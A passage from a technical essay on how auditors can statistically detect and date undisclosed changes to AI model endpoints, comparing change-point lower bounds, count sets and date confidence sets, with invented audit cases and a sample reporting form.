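The log could have split on any of 29 dates, and multiplying the probability by 29 to allow for this still gives only about 1 in 2.5 million. The auditor could therefore report at least one change with far more than 95% confidence, even if results were moderately correlated between days. The Opus log would be a harder test because its unusual and normal stretches before the release lasted only one or two days each. The auditor would have to count six changes with only two to four runs per stretch.

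## Does a set of counts serve an auditor better than one number?

An auditor can summarise a log with a point estimate of $K$, a lower bound, a two-sided set of counts, or confidence sets for the dates of the changes. The best choice depends on what the auditor has to decide.

| Question | Point estimate | Lower bound | Two-sided set | Date sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an undisclosed change? | Suggestive, with no error rate | Yes, if it exceeds the number disclosed | Yes, if every count in it exceeds the number disclosed | Yes, if a set contains no disclosed date |
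| Is the provider's list complete? | Cannot settle it | Can only show that it is not | Can support it, if every change is large and lasting | Can show that it is not, even when the counts agree |
| Does one provider change more often than another? | Useful if the same method covers both | Cannot settle it | Yes, if the two sets do not overlap | Little help |
| Must an old safety evaluation be repeated? | Useful for triage | Yes, if at least 1 since the evaluation | Adds little to the lower bound | Useful if the change came near the evaluation |

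A provider's list of changes is incomplete if any change went undisclosed. To accuse a provider of this, an auditor needs evidence that an extra change happened. Clearing the provider requires evidence that no extra change happened, which is much harder to get.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a provider discloses two updates for the year, and the auditor's 95% lower bound on the number of change-points is 3. If each disclosed update took effect in one step, they explain at most two change-points, so the list is incomplete. An honest provider with a complete list would face this accusation in at most 5% of such audits. Before making this accusation, the auditor should rule out staged releases and rollbacks.

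Simulations of CLOCC, Hore and Ramdas's distribution-free lower bound, show how well this comparison might work at a permitted error rate of 10%. The bound exceeded 2 in 2.9% of runs when the log had two changes, and was at least 3 in 97.4% of runs when it had three. An auditor checking a provider's list of two updates would therefore have wrongly accused 2.9% of honest providers and caught 97.4% of those hiding a third update. Real audits would probably catch fewer, because changes in these simulations could occur only on known dates.

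In another invented case, the provider again discloses two updates, but the auditor has a point estimate of 3 and an OPTICS set of $\{1, 2, 3, 4, 5\}$. An auditor who relied on the estimate would accuse the provider. The set gives no grounds for that, because it contains 2. But the set also gives almost no information. For a 365-day log, the usual rule for OPTICS allows candidates from 1 to 5, so the method has excluded none of them, and 3 is only the best of the five.

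Sun and Liu suggest using the size of the set to judge how well a detection algorithm works on a given log, and here the size is a clear reason to be cautious about the estimate. They also suggest ways to reduce a set to one number, such as choosing the count that best fits outside knowledge like the dates of known changes. This may be reasonable in genetics, but it is a bad rule for an audit with two opposed parties. The provider would choose 2, a suspicious auditor would choose 3, and neither choice would have a known error rate.

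Now suppose the provider discloses no updates and says that nothing changed. OPTICS as published cannot test this claim, since its candidates start at 1. CLOCC starts at zero. With $M$ random shuffles of the whole log, of which $r$ score as low as the real one, its p-value for no change is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+r}{1+M}.$$

If 4 of 999 shuffles score as low as the unshuffled data, $\hat p = 0.005$, and the auditor can report at least one change. If 120 do, $\hat p = 0.121$, and the lower bound on the number of changes is 0.

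### Testing the provider's own dates

A count does not use the dates in a provider's changelog, and an auditor can often do better by using them. CLOCC searches every possible set of change dates, but the auditor can test just the listed dates by shuffling the measurements only within the periods between them. A small p-value is evidence that something else changed during those periods. Hore and Ramdas do not discuss changelogs, but they prove that the p-value is valid for any fixed set of dates that contains all the true changes.

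In the twelve-day log used earlier, the scores are 0 for four days, 3 for the next four and 0 for the last four. Suppose the provider lists an update after day 4 but omits the rollback after day 8. CLOCC's lower bound for this log is 1, because it cannot reject a single change after day 3, so the bound is consistent with the one listed update. But the p-value for a single change after day 4, the date the provider gave, is 0.029, so the auditor can still reject the list at the 5% level.

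An update with no visible effect does not cause a problem, because if measurements are independent draws from one distribution, they still are after being split into two periods. An honest provider might fail the test, however, if a listed date is wrong. For example, if an update reached the auditor two days after the listed date, the measurements from those two days are in the wrong period. To reduce this risk, the auditor can leave out the days around each release, or test every date in an agreed window and use the largest p-value.

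A provider could also defeat the test by padding its list. If the list has an entry for every day, each period contains one measurement, so there is nothing to shuffle and the p-value is always 1. Weekly entries for "routine maintenance" would remove most of the test's power. The auditor should therefore require each entry to describe a specific change, and should collect the list before sharing any of the log.

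### Confidence sets for the dates

If the test rejects the list, the auditor will want to know when the missing change happened. *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) presents CONCH, a method for logs with exactly one change. CONCH applies the same shuffling test as CLOCC to each possible date and keeps the dates with p-values above 5%. Under CLOCC's assumptions, the set of kept dates contains the true date with at least 95% probability for a log of any length.

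Suppose the confidence set for a change runs from 14 to 22 May and the changelog's only entry is in August. The August update cannot explain the change unless the set is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases. If the entry were dated 18 May, that update could explain the change, but so could an undisclosed update on 16 May.

The set is wider when the change is smaller. In one experiment, Hore and Ramdas used 1,000 film reviews that switched from positive to negative after review 400, and the 95% set contained only positions 400 and 401. When the share of positive reviews fell from 60% to 40% instead, the set ran from 326 to 463. That range would cover about four and a half months for an auditor who logs one reply a day, but less than two days for one who logs 100 a day.

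*Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) describes the other method, MCP, which is named after the matrix it computes. To test a date, MCP goes through the measurements on each side one at a time and ranks each among those already taken from that side. If nothing else changed on that side, all ranks are equally likely. MCP uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to measure how far the ranks depart from an even spread, then combines the results from the two sides into one p-value.

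MCP represents the possibility of no change by the last position in the log, so if the set includes that position, there may have been no change. Tested at the 1% level, this part of the method gave false alarms in 0.9% of 1,000 simulated logs without a change, and it detected the change in all 1,000 logs where the level rose by two noise standard deviations.

CONCH gives narrower sets. Both papers simulate 1,000 measurements with a rise of that size after position 400. In single runs with the true distributions supplied, MCP's set ran from 359 to 435, while CONCH's contained only 397, 398 and 400. But CONCH assumes that a change occurred. In a log without one, every date has at least a 95% chance of staying in CONCH's set, so a set that covers most of the year may mean there was no change.

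Both methods are invalid in their basic form if measurements from different days are correlated. For CONCH, Hore and Ramdas offer a version that keeps only every $(m+1)$th measurement, counting outwards from the candidate date. It has exact coverage if measurements more than $m$ steps apart are independent and the series is otherwise stable on each side of the change. If dependence lasts four days, this version would use a fifth of the log for each candidate date.

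An auditor who starts from a live monitor's alarm has a different problem, because the alarm determines when the log ends. Saha and Ramdas (2026) construct date sets for this situation in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*. The coverage guarantee is conditional on a correct detection, so it does not apply when the alarm is false.

### Dates when there are several changes

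CONCH extends to several changes if the auditor knows how many there were. It then tests whole combinations of dates, and its finite-sample guarantee still holds. For two changes, a 365-day log has 66,066 possible pairs of dates, which is manageable, but testing every combination for three changes is much harder.

Both methods have a proposed shortcut for longer logs or more changes. An ordinary change-point method first estimates the number of changes and their dates. The auditor then cuts the log halfway between neighbouring estimated dates and looks for one change in each piece. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tried this on 1,500 measurements with four changes. Their four sets were 40 to 98 positions wide, and each contained the true date.

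Hore and Ramdas call these sets heuristic because they depend on the estimated count being right and on every estimated date being close enough to a true one. They prove coverage only for long logs, and only for a version that uses separate parts of the data to cut the log and to date the changes. If the cutting step misses a change, one piece of the log contains two changes, and no single date divides that piece into two unchanged parts. The set for that piece may then be empty or point to the wrong date. An auditor who wants to use the dates to settle a dispute about the number of changes therefore needs to know that number first.

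Using several sets also raises the chance that at least one is wrong. Four separate 95% sets may all be right only 80% of the time. To have 95% confidence in all four, the auditor should compute each at 98.75%.

Jang and Walther's LBD method avoids most of these difficulties because its guarantee covers all its intervals jointly and needs no preliminary estimate. If any interval contains no listed date, the list is missing at least one change.

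Suppose the provider lists updates on 22 March and 19 August, and LBD returns the intervals 20–24 March and 6–27 May. The lower bound is 2, which equals the number of listed updates, so an auditor who sees only the count has no reason to object. But neither listed update falls in the May interval, so the intervals show that the provider omitted an update, at the same 5% error rate.

### Which provider changes more often?

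Lower bounds cannot rank providers. If one endpoint has a lower bound of 4 and another has 1, the second may still have changed ten times in ways that were too small or brief to find. Two-sided sets can show a difference if they do not overlap, such as $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{4, 5, 6\}$. If each set has 97.5% coverage, the comparison has at least 95% confidence, but it depends on the upper end of $\{1, 2\}$ and the assumptions behind that limit.

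For this question, the best summary is often an estimated rate over many endpoints. In the field study by Chauvin and colleagues, Fireworks had nine detected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years and OpenAI had none in 6.9. If the two had the same rate and changes were independent, each detected change would have had a $4.1/11.0$, or 37%, chance of being at Fireworks. The probability that all nine were there is

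$$0.373^9 \approx 0.00014.$$

The two providers were not picked in advance, so the probability has to be multiplied by 90, the number of ordered pairs among ten providers, which raises it to about 0.012. That is still fairly strong evidence, but only if the nine detections are independent. If they came from only three events that each affected several endpoints, the probability would be 0.05 even before correcting for the choice of pair.

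The measurements also differed between providers. Fireworks returned log probabilities for five tokens and OpenAI for 20, so the detector averaged the shift over different numbers of tokens. The detector's threshold depended on each endpoint's past variation, so a provider with noisy endpoints could appear more stable than one with quiet endpoints. A fair ranking would need the same prompts, dates and number of tokens for every provider, and a similar detectability floor.

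### When should a safety evaluation be repeated?

An auditor deciding whether to repeat an old evaluation only needs to consider changes since its date. If the lower bound on the number of changes in that part of the log is at least 1, the auditor knows that the logged behaviour has changed and has good reason to repeat the evaluation. Whether the true count is one or four will seldom affect the decision.

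A count can mislead an auditor about whether an evaluation still applies. After an update and its rollback, the count is two, but the current system may be the one that the evaluators tested. Comparing today's outputs with outputs stored at the time of the evaluation is a better check than any estimate of $K$. The date of a change matters mainly when it is close to the evaluation. If a 95% confidence set for the date includes days before and after the evaluation, the auditor cannot tell which version the evaluators tested and should assume that the result is out of date.

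Which probe is used matters more than whether the auditor gets one number or a set of counts. The log probabilities after the letter "x" can shift without affecting safety, and the share of correctly formatted answers can stay the same while a model stops refusing dangerous requests. A log meant to show that a safety evaluation is still valid should include questions from that evaluation, asked in every mode that users can choose.

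The two errors also have different consequences here than in an accusation. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary evaluation, while a missed change may leave an unsafe system with a valid certificate. The auditor may therefore prefer a higher false-alarm rate. For a comparison at a known date, raising that rate from 5% to 20% lowers the smallest shift with an 80% chance of detection from 2.8 to about 2.1 standard errors.

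### The case for one number

A single number is easy to publish and to track from month to month, and it is enough for triage. Chauvin and colleagues present their method as a cheap monitor that can pass its alerts on to more thorough investigations. In that role, a wrong estimate leads the auditor to run another test but doesn't damage a provider's reputation, so it hardly matters that the estimate's error rate is unknown.

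Sets can be wide, which is a disadvantage, as when OPTICS kept all five candidates. A narrow answer from the same log would only hide the uncertainty, but an auditor can report that uncertainty without using a set. A lower bound of 1, reported with the size of change that the method could have found, conveys most of what a set of 1 to 5 does, and more clearly.

A set also doesn't show that its upper end needs stronger assumptions than its lower end. Stating the two ends separately solves this. For example, $\{2, 3, 4\}$ becomes "at least two changes, and at most four if every change was large enough and lasted long enough for the method to find".

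Misreading is harder to prevent. Some readers will wrongly take $\{2, 3, 4\}$ to mean "probably three". A provider that disclosed two updates might announce that the audit had confirmed its list, although the set is equally compatible with four updates, two of them hidden. The auditor can reduce this risk by writing that the log "does not exclude" a count of two, and never that it "confirms" any count.

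These objections are a good reason to lead with a lower bound. It is a single number, so it is as easy to publish as a point estimate, and it has a stated error rate. For an accusation, it is better than either a point estimate or a two-sided set. The two-sided set becomes useful when someone argues that there were *no more* than a certain number of changes, and that argument should include the assumptions behind the set's upper end.

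### Auditing many endpoints

An error rate of 5% is reasonable for one audit but not for a public list of offenders. If an agency ran a separate 5% test on each of the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, and no provider had hidden anything, it should expect up to $189 \times 0.05 \approx 9$ false accusations.

False accusations would also fall unevenly across providers. Chutes had 71 of the endpoints and DeepSeek had one. If the tests were independent and each gave false alarms exactly 5% of the time, an honest provider with 71 endpoints would have a 97% chance of at least one false accusation, compared with 5% for an honest provider with one endpoint.

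Under the Bonferroni correction, the auditor accuses an endpoint only if its p-value is at most $0.05/189 = 0.00026$. The chance of even one false accusation is then at most 5%, whether or not the endpoints are independent. But when the date of the change is known, the smallest shift with an 80% chance of detection rises from 2.8 to 4.5 standard errors, so detecting the same shift takes about 2.6 times as much data.

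False discovery rate control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false accusations among those that the agency makes. The usual procedure, named after Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the 189 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{189} \times 0.05.$$

The agency then flags the endpoints with the $i$ smallest p-values. The table shows how the rules might compare in an invented survey.

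| Rule | Largest p-value allowed | Endpoints flagged | What the rule limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | 0.05 | 40 | False flags to 5% of honest endpoints, on average |
| False discovery rate | 0.0079 | 30 | False flags to 5% of all flags, on average |
| Bonferroni | 0.00026 | 12 | The chance of any false flag to 5% |

With false discovery rate control, one or two of the 30 flags could easily be wrong. That is acceptable for a list of endpoints to investigate further, but the agency should use Bonferroni for a press release that names companies. The false discovery rate guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or to have a suitable kind of positive dependence, which may not hold for endpoints on the same host. A version that allows any dependence divides the 5% by about 5.8 for 189 tests, which gives up much of the extra sensitivity.

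If the agency publishes lower bounds only for the 30 flagged endpoints, it also has to correct those bounds for selection. If the endpoints are independent, computing each bound at a confidence of $1 - 0.05 \times 30/189$, or about 99.2%, keeps the expected share of wrong bounds within 5%.

When CLOCC uses $M$ random shuffles, its p-value cannot be smaller than $1/(M+1)$. With the 200 shuffles that Hore and Ramdas used in their experiments, the minimum is about 0.005, so no endpoint could pass the Bonferroni threshold, however obvious the change. An agency with 189 endpoints needs at least 3,779 shuffles for each test.

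### A form for reporting the result

The following form shows how an auditor could report on one endpoint. All entries are invented. The log contains 100 questions per day, and the daily score has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Probes | 100 fixed questions at noon each day, scored for correct format; new session for each question; default settings; one account |
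| Log | 1 January to 31 December; no missing days; no sign of correlation between days |
| Disclosed updates | 22 March and 19 August, each complete within a day |
| Lower bound | At least 3 changes, with 95% confidence (LBD, assuming independent normal noise) |
| Dates | 20–24 March, 6–27 May and 17–21 August, jointly with 95% confidence; no disclosed update falls in the May interval |
| Two-sided set | 3 to 5 changes, with nominal 90% coverage (OPTICS, candidates 0 to 10); the upper end assumes that every change was large and lasting |
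| Detectability floor | 80% chance of finding a shift of 4 points with 30 stable days on each side, 10 points with a week, or 25 points with one day |
| Endpoints tested | 1, so no correction for multiple tests |
| Finding | At least one change in the logged behaviour does not match a disclosed update; its cause is unknown |

If the lower bound had been zero, the auditor should have reported "no evidence of a change", and the detectability floor would have been the most informative entry.

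The auditor should choose the probes, methods, candidate counts and error rates before looking at the log. An auditor who tries several methods and reports the highest lower bound no longer has a 5% error rate, even if each method is valid on its own.
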